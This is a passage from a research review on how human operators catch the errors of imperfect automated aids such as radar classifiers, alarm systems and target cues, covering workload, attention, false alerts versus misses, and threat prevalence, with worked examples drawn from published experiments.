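where H(w) and F(w) are the person's true and false positive rates at that load. Subtracting the person's expected cost from the automation's gives the benefit of referring the contact, which Kaza and colleagues call the referral index.

The simple 12-second model supplies values of H and F for an illustration.

| Probability that the contact is hostile | Expected cost if the automation decides | If a person with 9 contacts decides | If a person with 15 contacts decides |
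|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.7 |
| 40% | 4.8 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 95% | 0.4 | 1.5 | 3.0 |

With these costs, both labels have the same expected cost at a probability of 40%, so the automation has no basis for choosing between them. Referring such a contact to the person saves 4 points if the person has nine contacts and 2.6 if the person has 15. Referring a contact that is almost certainly hostile raises the expected cost at either load, because the person misses at least 13% of hostile contacts and has not seen the evidence behind the automation's confidence. Referring a contact that is almost certainly harmless is barely worthwhile if the person has nine contacts and not worthwhile if the person has 15.

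For each possible load, the rule calculates every contact's index, picks the contacts with the highest values and adds up their benefits. It then chooses the load with the largest total. Kaza and colleagues proved that this minimises the expected loss under their assumptions. The rule requires only people's error rates at each load, not a theory of how they make decisions.

To test the rule, they gave a new group of participants contacts from 12 batches of 30. The automation used a cruder decision tree than the participants did, with a true positive rate of 81% and a false positive rate of 18%. For each batch, participants did one round in which the rule chose their contacts and another in which the computer chose seven at random. Seven was the best fixed number, given the error rates of the people and the automation.

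The rule produced lower total costs than random selection, and the difference was too large and consistent across the 14 participants with valid data to be chance. The rule referred between 70 and 100 contacts over the 12 rounds, while random selection referred 84, so the benefit came mainly from which contacts people saw. In computer simulations with batches of 20 contacts, the rule cut costs by at least 15% compared with random selection. A version that chose contacts by their index but kept the load constant did almost as well, and may suit operators who find a changing load stressful.

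Random selection is a weak baseline because it ignores all information about the automation's uncertainty. Comparing the more elaborate calculation with a simple alternative, such as referring the seven contacts for which the automation's uncertainty was highest, would show how much the added complexity helps.

The rule, like the calculations for the ideal operator, assumes that the person and the automation err independently on contacts of the same kind. People in the experiment had a more detailed decision tree, so they could often resolve contacts that the automation could not. Referring a contact that confuses both would help less than the formula predicts.

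A more basic limit is that the automation alone decides the contacts it keeps, which made up more than two-thirds of the total in the experiment. If it is confidently wrong about one, no person can catch the error. The rule leaves those errors uncorrected in order to improve decisions on uncertain contacts. This may be worthwhile on average, but it would be hard to accept if each hostile label could lead to a missile launch.

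### Cross-checking alarms with more to do

Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, came closer to measuring how a heavier workload affects whether people catch an aid's errors. In four experiments, 256 students ran a simulated chemical plant. About six containers of product a minute went through an automated quality check, which showed a red light for those it classified as faulty and a green light for the rest. Participants had five seconds to send each container for rework or let it pass. Between containers, they did mental arithmetic to order chemicals.

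The aid detected 80% of the faulty containers and wrongly flagged 40% of the good ones. Manzey and colleagues varied the share of faulty containers between groups, from about 5% to about 82%, so that the proportion of correct alerts ranged from 10% to 90%.

In one experiment, participants had no way to check the lights. When only 10% of alerts were correct, they ended up acting on about 16% of them. In another experiment, participants could call up an image that always showed whether the container was faulty. Each check took about eight seconds, during which they could not order chemicals. Participants checked most alerts even when 90% were false, and in that group they made the right decision on 98% of alerts. But checking reduced the number of orders they completed. In the groups where half the alerts or fewer were correct, the average was 61 orders, compared with 75 in the experiment without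 checks.

Manzey and colleagues then tried two ways of discouraging checks. Lengthening each check to about 14 seconds reduced checking somewhat, but participants still checked alerts more often than they did anything else unless 90% of the alerts were correct. Adding a third task, in which participants opened and closed valves to replace coolant, had a more selective effect.

| What the aid showed | Most common response with two tasks | Most common response with three tasks |
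|---|---|---|
| Alert, 10% correct | Check it | Ignore it |
| Alert, 30% or 50% correct | Check it | Check it |
| Alert, 70% correct | Check it | Accept it |
| Alert, 90% correct | Accept it | Accept it |

Participants with three tasks also checked far fewer all-clears (green lights) than those with two. When 93% of green lights were correct, participants with two tasks checked about 40% of them, and those with three checked about 9%. Participants with three tasks almost never overruled a green light without checking it, and they couldn't tell whether it was wrong until they checked. Their catch rate for wrong all-clears must therefore have been close to the share they checked. About 70 of every 1,000 green lights were wrong, so people with two tasks would have caught roughly 28 of them and people with three tasks about six.

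Participants may have ignored some alerts only because they could not answer within five seconds. But participants who had three tasks ignored few alerts when 30% or more were correct, so lack of time cannot fully explain the ignored alerts. Participants seem to have decided which alerts were worth checking and to have become more selective when they had more to do.

It is less clear why the extra task changed the pattern more than the longer check did. Both gave participants a reason to check less, the longer check by taking more time and the extra task by giving them something else to do with that time. Perhaps people find it easier to put up with a slow check than to check while keeping track of three tasks. The comparison is also rough, because each version was a separate experiment with its own students, and the groups with three tasks had only 12 people each.

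### Army aviators with four tasks

Professional operators may cope with load differently from students. *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) studied 17 US Army aviators with an average of nearly 2,200 flight hours. In each of four five-minute trials, the aviators simultaneously monitored gauges, answered radio calls, tracked a target and managed fuel-like resources. They could hand any of the four tasks to automation at any time, and the system prompted them to do so when their performance slipped. The automation was 70% reliable in half the trials and 90% reliable in the rest.

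The aviators were more likely to accept a prompt when their workload was high. They rated their workload at an average of 20.8 when they accepted and 15.9 when they did not. However, they used the 70% automation about as much as the 90% automation, and their answers to trust questionnaires did not predict how much they used the automation.

This suggests that busy professionals may accept help because they need it and pay little attention to its quality. If so, operators under a heavy load could depend most on an aid when they have the least time to check it. But the evidence is thin. With only 17 aviators and short trials, Ranes and colleagues could easily have missed a modest effect of reliability, and the aviators may have had too little time to notice the difference. Ranes and colleagues suggest that the aviators found both levels of reliability good enough.

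The study also recorded whether aviators switched the automation on and how long they left it on, but not whether they noticed its mistakes. Task scores rose by about one point for every 10% increase in use, so by the study's own measure the aviators used the automation sensibly. Yet they did not report a lower workload when they used it more. Ranes and colleagues think the aviators kept monitoring the automation. If so, heavy use is not always unchecked use. The researchers recorded the aviators' eye movements, which could test this, but did not include them in the analysis.

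### Is it complacent to check a reliable aid rarely?

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 that missing a failure does not prove an operator was complacent. An operator with several things to watch cannot watch them all continuously, and a sensible one will look least often at whatever seldom goes wrong. If the best schedule is to look at a reliable instrument once a minute, and a failure is visible for 15 seconds, an operator who follows that schedule will miss three failures in four. On this view, researchers should call operators complacent only if they check less often than they should.

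Much of the evidence above fails this test. People who detect failures efficiently when they have nothing else to do, but miss them when they are also flying, may be dividing their attention just as they should. So may people who miss a single failure in three sessions, since such a rare event hardly justifies constant watching. Sensible division of attention less easily explains why people monitored automation less well when its reliability was constant than when it varied. But varying reliability may teach people that the automation's performance can change, which is a good reason to keep checking it.

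In Manzey and colleagues' experiments, a right decision about a container earned two points and a wrong one lost two, so correcting an error was worth four. A check took eight seconds, in which a participant could instead earn a little over one point by completing about three-quarters of an order. By this rough estimate, checking raised the expected score only if the response the participant would otherwise have made had at least a 29% chance of being wrong.

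By that standard, participants with two tasks checked too much. They checked about 40% of green lights, which were wrong only 7% of the time, and most of the alerts that they could have ignored with a 10% chance of error. The extra task made them check less, which moved them closer to the best strategy, as Manzey and colleagues also concluded. So although the share of wrong green lights they caught fell from roughly 40% to 9%, they probably used their time better.

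The objection is therefore strong, but the missed errors are still not acceptable. Participants lost four points for an error in this laboratory game, and checking matters far more if a wrong all-clear could lead to the loss of a ship.

How often operators should check an aid also depends on how often it is wrong, which they can learn only by checking it or being told the outcome. An operator who stops checking because an aid has been reliable will not notice when it becomes less reliable, for example because an enemy has changed tactics. Some checks are therefore worthwhile for what they reveal about the aid, even if they are unlikely to find an error. Manzey and colleagues' participants did not need such checks, because the experimenters had told them exactly how reliable the aid was and kept its reliability constant.

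Whether a missed error counts as complacency also affects what an organisation should do about it. Operators who check less than they should might improve with better information about the aid or the consequences of its errors, but those who already use their time as well as possible will not catch more errors by trying harder. An operator who has two minutes, spends 40% of that time on the radio and needs 12 seconds per check can check only six labels.

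## Attention drawn to the wrong task

An operator who has time to check every label can still miss an error by spending too long on the wrong contact. Suppose the operator has two minutes to check ten contacts, which is just enough at 12 seconds each. One contact flashes red, and the operator spends 90 seconds confirming that it is hostile. The aid's only mistake is a bomber near the edge of the screen, which it has labelled harmless. In the remaining 30 seconds, the operator can check only two of the other nine contacts and will probably not reach the bomber.

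### What attracts an operator's gaze

The psychologist Christopher Wickens and his colleagues developed a model of where people look while they work, called SEEV after its four factors. Salience is how much something stands out. Effort is how much work it takes to look at it, such as turning the head or opening another display. Expectancy is how often the person expects to find something new there, and value is how much that information matters to the person's tasks. In its simplest form, the model gives each place on a display a score:

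attraction = salience − effort + expectancy + value,

with a weight on each factor. The higher the score, the more likely the person is to look there next. On a screen where an aid marks some contacts as high-threat, the mark can change all four.

| Factor | Contact marked high-threat | Contact marked low-threat |
|---|---|---|
| Salience | Bright, flashing or announced by a sound | Dim, steady and silent |
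| Effort | Often at the top of a list or already selected | The operator may have to search for it and open its details |
| Expectancy | The operator expects it to turn, speed up or fire | The operator expects nothing to happen |
| Value | Ignoring it could cost lives | Ignoring it seems safe, if the label is right |

Expectancy and value can be good reasons to look at a contact, and effort is a valid reason not to. Salience is not a good reason to look, because a flashing contact is no more likely to be mislabelled than a steady one with the same label.

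The model predicts fairly well where pilots look. Wickens and Sebok report a correlation of 0.85 between its predictions and how pilots divided their attention across a realistic 747 cockpit. An extended version predicted how quickly and accurately pilots noticed important changes on their displays, with correlations above 0.95. Those correlations were calculated across conditions, so they do not show how well the model predicts what an individual pilot will notice. Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009) tested the extended model on unexpected events that pilots had failed to notice. They point out that many aircraft accidents happened partly because nobody noticed an inconspicuous event outside the centre of vision.

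### Errors on contacts marked low-threat

The aid's marks guide the operator's gaze, which is useful when the aid is right. When it is wrong, the effect depends on the kind of error. A false alert draws the operator's gaze to the mislabelled contact, which gives the operator a chance to notice the mistake, whereas a wrong all-clear steers the gaze away from it. The model therefore predicts that errors on contacts marked low-threat will get the least scrutiny.

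The same aid, which is right about 90% of threats and 90% of non-threats, now assesses 1,000 contacts, half of them hostile. It raises 500 alerts, 50 of them false, and gives 500 all-clears, 50 of them wrong. In this example, the operator has time for 500 checks and picks contacts at random within the alerts and within the all-clears.

| How the operator divides the checks | False alerts examined | Wrong all-clears examined |
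|---|---|---|
| 250 alerts and 250 all-clears | 25 of 50 | 25 of 50 |
| 400 alerts and 100 all-clears | 40 of 50 | 10 of 50 |

The operator examines 50 errors either way, but favouring the alerts leaves 40 mislabelled hostile contacts unexamined instead of 25. Favouring the alerts is the worse choice if missing an attacker is worse than firing needlessly, and the better choice if the reverse is true. The operator may also examine a false alert and still not recognise it as false.

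A direct test of the prediction would show operators a crowded screen, have the aid err equally often on high-threat and low-threat marks, and compare how many errors of each kind the operators caught. Manzey and colleagues' chemical-plant experiments come fairly close, because participants with two tasks generally checked more of the red lights than of the green ones. But the containers arrived one at a time, so they did not compete for attention on a screen. In addition, most green lights were correct, so it was sensible to check them less.

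Chen and Terrence (2008), in *The Effects of Imperfect Automation on Concurrent Performance*, summarise an earlier experiment of theirs in which gunners in a simulated tank looked for hostile and neutral targets while operating a robot. When a perfectly reliable aid pointed out only the hostile targets, the gunners found more of those but fewer of the neutral ones. Chen and Terrence think the cues let gunners switch between tasks more efficiently, so they spent less time looking around for themselves. This fits the prediction, but it does not show gunners missing automation errors, because the aid had not mislabelled the neutral targets.

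In a more recent study, *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025) had 36 trained military personnel search sonar images of the sea floor for three types of object. The aid circled possible examples of only one type, the priority for that session. Each set of images contained five objects of the priority type and five of the other two types, so the study could have shown whether the circles drew attention away from the uncued types. However, its hit rates counted only the priority type. When they were rested, participants found about 79% of those objects both with and without the aid. Across the sessions, they accepted between 21% and 27% of the circles that the aid had drawn around the wrong thing.

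### How two unreliable aids moved pilots' gaze

Alerts also affect how operators divide their attention between tasks. An aid is false-alert-prone if most of its errors are false alerts, and miss-prone if most are missed events. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) tracked student pilots' eyes to see how each kind of aid changed where the pilots looked.

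The 39 pilots flew a simulated drone to a series of targets and reported what they saw there. On the way, they searched a camera view for small camouflaged targets and watched a set of gauges for system failures. There were ten failures, each lasting 30 seconds. One group had no aid, and another had an aid that sounded an alarm at every failure and gave no false alerts. The other two groups had aids that Wickens and colleagues describe as 60% reliable. The false-alert-prone aid raised three false alerts and missed one failure, while the miss-prone aid missed three failures and raised one false alert. The experimenters told pilots which kind of error to expect.

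| | No aid | Perfect aid | False-alert-prone aid | Miss-prone aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent looking at the gauges | 13% | 6% | 11% | 19% |
| Time spent looking at the camera view | 50% | 59% | 56% | 46% |
| Delay before first look at the gauges when busy | 19 s | 4.5 s | 16 s | 4 s |
| Failures detected when busy | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |
| Camouflaged targets found when not busy | 89% | 82% | 75% | 61% |

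The delay is measured from the alarm, or from the start of the failure for pilots without an aid. The gaze shares cover quiet stretches of the flight, when the pilots were not inspecting a target.

With the perfect aid, pilots could largely ignore the gauges until the alarm sounded. Pilots with the miss-prone aid had to keep checking the gauges, and looked at them even more than pilots with no aid did. This seems to have left them less time for the camera view, where they found the fewest camouflaged targets. The evidence about the camera view is weak, however, because the difference in viewing time between the two unreliable aids narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the differences in targets found were even less certain.

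False alerts had a much clearer effect on how the pilots responded to an alarm. When busy with the camera, pilots with the false-alert-prone aid took about 16 seconds to look at the gauges after an alarm, roughly four times as long as pilots with either of the other two aids. They then took about another seven seconds to respond, presumably to make sure that the alarm was real. By then most of the 30 seconds had gone. The aid announced nine of the ten failures, yet when busy these pilots detected only 42% of them. They were sceptical enough to catch false alerts, but they also ignored true ones or responded to them late.

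It is harder to explain why the miss-prone group detected only 58% of failures when busy, compared with 92% for pilots without an aid. The miss-prone group may have watched the gauges during quiet stretches but relied on the alarm once they had a target to inspect. The gaze shares cannot confirm or rule this out because they leave out the busy periods.

The comparison with unaided pilots has another problem. When busy, those pilots took an average of 19 seconds to look at the gauges but only about 11 seconds to report a failure, though they almost certainly looked before reporting. The two averages probably cover different trials, so the 19-second average is weak evidence.

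### People respond differently to the same aid

Which kind of aid draws attention to the wrong task may depend on the operator. Chen and Terrence (2008) had 24 students act as the gunner in a simulated tank. On each 15-minute drive, the gunners had to fire at ten hostile targets and report ten civilians. They also used a robot to look for targets elsewhere and answered questions over the radio. An aid showed the direction of hostile targets with an on-screen icon and a vibrating belt. For half the students, it alerted them to all ten hostile targets but also gave eight false alerts. For the other half, it alerted them to only two of the ten and gave no false alerts.

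On average, students found 66% of the hostile targets with the false-alert-prone aid and 55% with the miss-prone one. Even if the miss-prone group found both cued targets every time, they must also have found about 43% of the eight targets the aid missed. So they caught a fair number of wrong all-clears while doing two other jobs.

The aids' effects differed greatly between students, which the averages don't show. Before the experiment, the students had rated their own ability to concentrate and to switch between tasks. Those who rated themselves high found more hostile targets with the miss-prone aid, while those who rated themselves low found more with the false-alert-prone aid. The same pattern appeared in the robot task.

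Chen and Terrence infer that confident multitaskers often disregarded the false-alert-prone aid and searched for themselves when the aid was miss-prone. Less confident multitaskers seem to have depended on both aids. This worked with the false-alert-prone aid, which cued every hostile target, but failed with the miss-prone aid, which cued only two. Their dependence on the miss-prone aid also seemed to grow as the robot task became harder, though the group was too small to confirm this. Dividing 24 students by both aid and self-rating leaves about six in each group, so all of these findings need to be tested with more people.

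The students found fewer civilians when they had to drive the robot by hand than when it mostly drove itself. Driving requires constant input, so it can hold a person's attention even when more important events are happening elsewhere.

Students also found fewer civilians with the false-alert-prone aid than with the miss-prone one (about 36% against 49%), as would be expected if frequent cues to hostile targets drew attention away from everything else. But Chen and Terrence report the difference as reliable only for students with high self-ratings. Even that is uncertain, because their test of whether the aid's effect depended on self-rating corresponds to a p-value of about 0.08, above the usual 0.05 cutoff.

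### Cues that point to the wrong place

An aid can correctly detect a threat but mark the wrong location. Kunar's volunteers missed more cancers when the aid drew its box around the wrong part of the mammogram. *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems* (Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues, 2025) tested whether alarms in the wrong place also affect professional airport screeners.

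The researchers analysed results from 99 of the 112 screeners in the experiment. Each screener judged 534 X-ray images of bags, with up to 15 seconds per bag. About a quarter of the bags contained a bomb, a gun or a knife. The aid searched only for explosives. It put a red frame around 75% of the bombs and around something harmless in 32 other bags. For one group of screeners, all 32 bags were harmless. For a second group, all 32 contained a gun or a knife outside the frame. A third group had 16 bags of each kind.

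Screeners' detection rate for knives was about eight percentage points lower when some of the frames were misplaced than when all the wrong frames were on harmless bags. The drop was smaller for guns, which are easier to recognise. Every group detected between 90% and 93% of the bombs.

The eight-point difference probably understates the harm done by each misplaced frame, because only half of the bags with knives in the second group had one. If screeners did as well as usual on the other half, their detection rate must have been about 16 points lower on the bags with misplaced frames.

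By the same reasoning, misplaced frames should have made the third group miss only about half as many knives overall as the second, because only a quarter of its bags with knives had a misplaced frame. Yet the third group did at least as badly. Huegli and colleagues suggest that the second group learned to keep searching because every wrong frame meant that the bag contained a gun or a knife. In the third group, a wrong frame could equally mean that the bag was harmless.

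Many of the screeners who missed a knife may have known that the alarm was wrong. Screeners recognised most of the misplaced frames as mistakes, but rejecting an explosives alarm does not reveal a knife elsewhere in the bag. An operator who correctly dismisses a cue may feel that the search is finished and stop looking. Huegli and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation, and response times are consistent with it, because screeners took no longer when misplaced frames gave them an extra object to inspect. But the researchers did not track eye movements, so they cannot rule out that screeners looked at the knives without recognising them.

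The result also bears on the prediction about low-threat marks, because an alarm for a bomb, the most dangerous kind of object, made screeners worse at finding a less dangerous one. However, *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support* (Warden, Wickens and colleagues, 2023) describes earlier work by Yeh, Wickens and others in which cues on a head-mounted display made people less likely to detect higher-priority threats that had no cue. A strong enough cue may therefore draw people's attention even when they value other events more.

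Warden and colleagues' own experiment used an augmented-reality headset, which overlays images on the wearer's view. Their 56 participants studied a picture of an object made of coloured blocks, then looked for it among 48 similar objects around a room. Sometimes they had no cue, and at other times the headset showed an arrow pointing to the object, a map marking its position, or an icon that kept its picture in view. For half the participants, a look-alike replaced the target on two of the 12 trials with each cue. The arrow and the map then indicated the look-alike, and the correct answer was that the target was not there.

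Participants chose correctly 89% of the time when the arrow was right and 13% of the time when it was wrong, compared with about 65% without a cue. With the icon, accuracy fell from 80% when it was right to 43% when it was wrong. Participants hesitated longer when the cue was wrong, so some may have suspected a mistake, but with the arrow they usually chose the look-alike.

Warden and colleagues conclude that the most helpful cue when right was also the most harmful when wrong. This is plausible, but the arrow and the icon did not mislead people in the same way. The icon still showed the true target, though the target was no longer in the room. Participants with the icon could compare it with the object in front of them, while those with the arrow had to rely on memory. Some of the gap between 13% and 43% may therefore reflect how hard it was to check the object, not how strongly the cue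 drew attention. The percentages are also rough, because each participant had only two such trials per cue.

### False alerts, misses and the operator's other tasks

Researchers disagree about whether false alerts or misses do more harm to an operator's other tasks. One view is that each kind of error has a separate effect. False alerts reduce compliance, so operators respond slowly or not at all when the alarm sounds, while misses reduce reliance, so operators keep watching the raw data and neglect their other tasks. According to Chen and Terrence, the experiments reported in Dixon and Wickens's 2006 paper, *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control*, largely supported this view. If the view is right, misses should do more harm to other tasks.

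The rival view is that false alerts damage both, because they make operators distrust the aid even when it is silent. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley interpreted their steering experiment this way. In it, false alerts hurt steering at least as much as misses did. The drone pilots' gaze gives this view some support. Pilots whose aid was prone to false alerts looked at the gauges for about twice as long as pilots with the perfect aid, although the false-alert-prone aid missed only one failure in ten.

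*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (Wickens and Colcombe) found the opposite. Student pilots had to keep a moving cursor on target while watching a small traffic display for aircraft that would come too close. A new aircraft appeared every ten seconds, and about half were on a conflicting course. In the first experiment, the alerting aid made equal numbers of false alerts and misses. In the second, with different pilots, it made four times as many false alerts as misses. The second group had about 11% less error in keeping the cursor on target and was much better at telling conflicts from harmless traffic (a d′ of 3.4 against 1.9).

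Wickens and Colcombe suggest that pilots in the second experiment spent less time watching for conflicts that the aid might have missed. They could not fully explain the large improvement in d′, because the aid was only slightly more sensitive in the second experiment. Each experiment had only 12 pilots, so the two groups may have differed in ability. The aid in the first experiment was balanced between false alerts and misses, so the study did not compare a false-alert-prone aid with a miss-prone one.

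The number of alerts may help explain why these results differ. An aid prone to false alerts frees attention because operators do not need to watch for missed events, but it takes up attention each time it interrupts them with a false alert. Whether it frees more attention than it takes up should therefore depend on how many more alerts it raises than the aid it is compared with.

| Operator's situation | Alerts from the comparison aid | Alerts from the false-alert-prone aid | Effect of the false-alert-prone aid on the other task |
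|---|---|---|---|
| Cockpit traffic display, per 80 aircraft | 46 | 58 | Better steering |
| Drone gauges, per ten failures | 8 | 12 | More camouflaged targets found, but uncertain |
| Tank gunner with a robot, per drive | 2 | 18 | Depended on the person |
| Steering while watching one gauge, per 80 trials | 8 | 72 | Steering at least as bad |

The false-alert-prone aid did best where it raised only a few more alerts than the other aid, and worst where it raised nine times as many. The four experiments differ in too many other ways to establish the cause, but the pattern suggests that neither kind of error is always worse for the operator's other tasks.

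The form of the alert may also matter. In Wickens and Colcombe's second experiment, where alerts were more frequent, pilots steered slightly worse when a voice announced conflicts than when the edge of the traffic display changed colour, though the difference could be due to chance. There was no such difference in the first experiment. A voice is hard to ignore, which is useful when the alert is true and the other task can wait.

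False alerts might also seem more harmful because people notice them more than misses, which may pass unseen. Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, tested this with 68 participants who monitored drones using a collision-avoidance aid. The researchers made the aid's misses as noticeable as its false alerts, and the two kinds of error then reduced trust by similar amounts. But participants still complied less with the false-alert-prone aid and relied less on the miss-prone one, which supports the view that the errors have separate effects on behaviour.

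Yamani (2025) adds in *The Interacting Roles of Attention Allocation and Trust* that lower trust helped explain the change in compliance but not in reliance. People may therefore watch for missed events because they have learned that the aid misses some, regardless of how much they trust it. The unreliable aids were wrong about 30% of the time, a rate Yamani calls unrealistically high. These results concern responses to the aid, so they do not show which kind of error harms other tasks more.

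Wickens and Colcombe recommend setting an aid to raise more false alerts than misses, but warn against going too far. About 70% of the alerts in their second experiment were correct, because half the aircraft were on a conflicting course. Where threats are rare, most alerts may be false, as with Cazares's imaginary cargo scanner. An operator with such an aid would face far more interruptions for each real threat than the pilots in that experiment did, and could easily stay on another task during a genuine alarm, as the drone pilots did when they kept looking at the camera.

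## A higher threat share and a more complex task together

During a real attack, an air-defence crew would probably see a higher share of hostile contacts than on a quiet night, and a more complicated picture as well. It is natural to suppose that the two together make operators worse at rejecting the aid's errors. The argument for this needs four premises:

1. Threats take longer to handle than non-threats.
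2. Complexity lengthens each check.
3. The operator's time is limited.
4. The operator accepts every recommendation that goes unchecked.

If all four are true, a higher share of threats leaves operators less time for checks, a more complex task means they can fit fewer checks into that time, and they miss the errors in the recommendations they don't check.

### Twenty contacts in a minute

Suppose that 20 contacts arrive in 60 seconds. The operator needs five seconds to handle a threat, one second to handle a non-threat and four seconds to check a label. The aid mislabels two contacts at random, and a check always reveals whether a label is right. (Handling time here depends on what the contact really is. If it depended on the label, the operator would have slightly less time for checks, but the pattern would be the same.)

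At a 20% share, handling four threats and 16 non-threats takes 36 seconds, which leaves 24 seconds for six checks. An operator who checks six of the 20 contacts catches an average of 0.6 of the two errors. At a 40% share, handling takes 52 seconds, and the remaining eight seconds allow only two checks, which catch an average of 0.2 errors. If a check takes eight seconds instead of four, these averages halve to 0.3 and 0.1.

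For a threat share p of up to 50% and a check that takes c seconds, the average number of errors caught is

(4 − 8p)/c.

At a 50% share, the operator has no time for checks. Under the formula, slower checks halve the number of errors caught at both the lower and the higher share, so the absolute loss is larger at 20%, where the operator was catching more errors to begin with. The two factors would reinforce each other only if complexity also slowed the handling of threats. If each threat took six seconds instead of five, the operator would still have 20 seconds for checks at a 20% share, but none at 40%.

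### Checking the doubtful labels first

So far the operator has picked contacts to check at random. A better plan is to start with whichever kind of recommendation is less likely to be right. At both of these threat shares, alerts are less likely to be right, because most contacts are harmless and so most of the aid's errors are false alerts.

| Threat share | Time per check | Checks | Errors caught at random | Errors caught, alerts first |
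|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 s | 6 | 0.6 | 1.7 |
| 40% | 4 s | 2 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 20% | 8 s | 3 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 40% | 8 s | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

At a 20% threat share, an operator who checks alerts first catches more errors with slow checks (0.9) than one who checks at random does with fast checks (0.6). At a 40% share, checking alerts first helps little. The operator has fewer checks, and each check of an alert is less likely to find an error because about 14% of alerts are false, compared with 31% at a 20% share.

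However, at a 20% threat share with four-second checks, an operator who starts with alerts catches only about half as many wrong all-clears as one who checks at random. At 40%, the operator who starts with alerts never reaches the all-clears. In air defence, missing these errors could outweigh the gain from checking alerts first.

Above a 50% share, all-clears become less trustworthy than alarms, and a higher share makes the aid's errors easier to locate. An operator who has time for three checks at any share, and starts with the less trustworthy kind, would catch an average of 0.9 errors at a 20% share, 0.3 at 50% and 0.9 at 80%. If threats are slow to handle, a higher share always leaves less time for checks, but it makes errors harder to locate only up to 50%.

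### Do threats take longer?

Labelling a contact as a threat need not take longer than labelling it harmless. In Kaza and colleagues' radar task, participants answered four or five questions in a decision tree for each contact, whether it was hostile or not. The extra time is more likely to come afterwards, when the operator has to report the threat, warn it off or fire at it. The premise that threats take more time is therefore plausible for air defence, but how much time they add will vary a lot from job to job.

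Threats may also be harder to recognise. In *Human Autonomy Teaming and AI Metacognition in Maritime Threat Assessment* (Schulze, Gallant and colleagues, 2026), 35 people, mostly students, classified 30 vessels in each 12-minute scenario without an aid. Participants counted how many of a vessel's seven features looked suspicious. Up to two meant friendly, three or four uncertain, and five or more suspect. They classified 96% to 98% of friendly vessels correctly, depending on the scenario, but only 60% to 75% of suspects.

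The rule is the same at both ends of the scale, so it does not explain the gap. Schulze and colleagues think participants were cautious about calling anything a threat, since most mistakes put a vessel one category too low. The vessels' features also changed during each scenario, so some participants may not have rechecked a vessel that had become suspicious. But the experiment measured accuracy, not the time spent on each vessel, so it shows at most that threats were harder to judge.

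Even if threats take longer to handle, some of the extra time may also serve as a check. An operator who spends five seconds preparing to engage an aircraft may notice that it is an airliner. If handling an alert always revealed whether it was false, the operator in the example could use every check on the all-clears. With four-second checks, the operator would then catch an average of 1.7 errors at a 20% threat share and 1.3 at 40%. The higher share would still reduce the number caught, but proportionally far less than when the operator caught 0.6 and 0.2.

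### Does complexity lengthen each check?

Spending more time on a contact helps if the task is complex because there are more displays to open or more steps to follow. It may not help if the contact is ambiguous, because an operator can look at it for longer and learn nothing.

People may also not spend the extra time. The medical students in the prescribing experiment spent little more time reading references in complex cases than in simple ones, although they had more than twice as many medicines to check. An operator who does this makes the same number of checks, but less thoroughly. In the example, six quick checks that each have a 50% chance of exposing an error catch as many errors as three thorough ones, so the second premise can be false without changing the result.

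### Is time short enough to matter?

The argument applies only when the operator doesn't have time to check everything. If the same 20 contacts arrived over two minutes instead of one, an operator with four-second checks could check all 20 at a 20% share and 17 at a 40% share, and would catch 1.7 errors instead of 2. A higher share may therefore have little effect on operators with time to spare, but it could overwhelm a crew that was already busy. Kaza and colleagues' participants, who could label about ten radar contacts in two minutes, ran short of time somewhere between nine and 12 contacts.

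### What happens to unchecked recommendations?

The fourth premise is roughly right for all-clears but often wrong for alerts. The busiest participants in Manzey and colleagues' chemical plant study almost never overruled a green light without checking it. With alerts, Wiczorek and Manzey point out in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments* that operators whose alarms are often false may start to ignore them, which harms safety, or check all of them, which lowers productivity.

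Manzey and colleagues describe two ways people respond to alarms they cannot check. Some respond to all of them or to none, which is the rational policy if every alarm looks the same. Others match their response rate to the share of alarms that are true, so someone who knows that 30% are true responds to about 30% of all alarms. In a 1995 experiment by Bliss and colleagues, most participants matched their response rate in this way, and about 10% responded to all alarms or none.

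Someone who matches the odds rejects 90% of false alerts when 10% of alerts are true, but only 10% of false alerts when 90% are true. This person gets much worse at rejecting false alerts as threats become common, without ever looking at the evidence. So the combined claim about false alerts does not depend on the fourth premise. If anything, people's habit of ignoring dubious alarms makes the effect of the threat share larger. But when 10% of alerts are true, the person who matches the odds also rejects 90% of the true ones, so their high rejection rate does not reflect a skill worth preserving.

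The outcome also depends on what the system does when the operator doesn't respond. Some systems act on a recommendation unless the operator vetoes it, while others wait for the operator's consent. Systems that wait for consent take no action on an alert the operator never reaches, so a false alert does no harm, but a true alert goes unanswered.

### An experiment that varied both factors

In *Exploring the Performance Consequences of Target Prevalence and Ecological Display Designs*, Kneeland, Houpt and Bennett varied both the share of targets and the difficulty of the judgement in one experiment with an imperfect aid. They analysed data from 56 psychology students, after excluding six others for low accuracy or incomplete data.

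The students acted as factory workers. A vertical bar showed the amount of raw material available, and they had to accept short bars for production and reject long ones, as quickly and accurately as possible. Long bars were the targets and made up about 10% of the bars for one group and about 50% for the other. In the difficult version, the lengths within each category varied twice as much as in the easy version, so the two categories overlapped more.

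Each student worked with four displays:

- **No support:** the bar alone.
- **Line:** a horizontal line halfway between the average short bar and the average long one.
- **Aid:** a colour on the bar, green for short and red for long, which was right 95% of the time.
- **Both:** the line, coloured by the aid.

Each student first judged 800 bars without the aid as training, then judged 1,600 more, 200 for each combination of display and difficulty. They learned after every answer whether it was right. The figures below are averages of the easy and difficult versions.

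| Long bars | Display | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion | Response time | Long bars missed | Short bars rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | No support | 1.9 | 0.5 | 0.43 s | 65% | 2% |
| 10% | Line | 2.3 | 0.5 | 0.48 s | 54% | 2% |
| 10% | Aid | 2.1 | 0.5 | 0.50 s | 55% | 2% |
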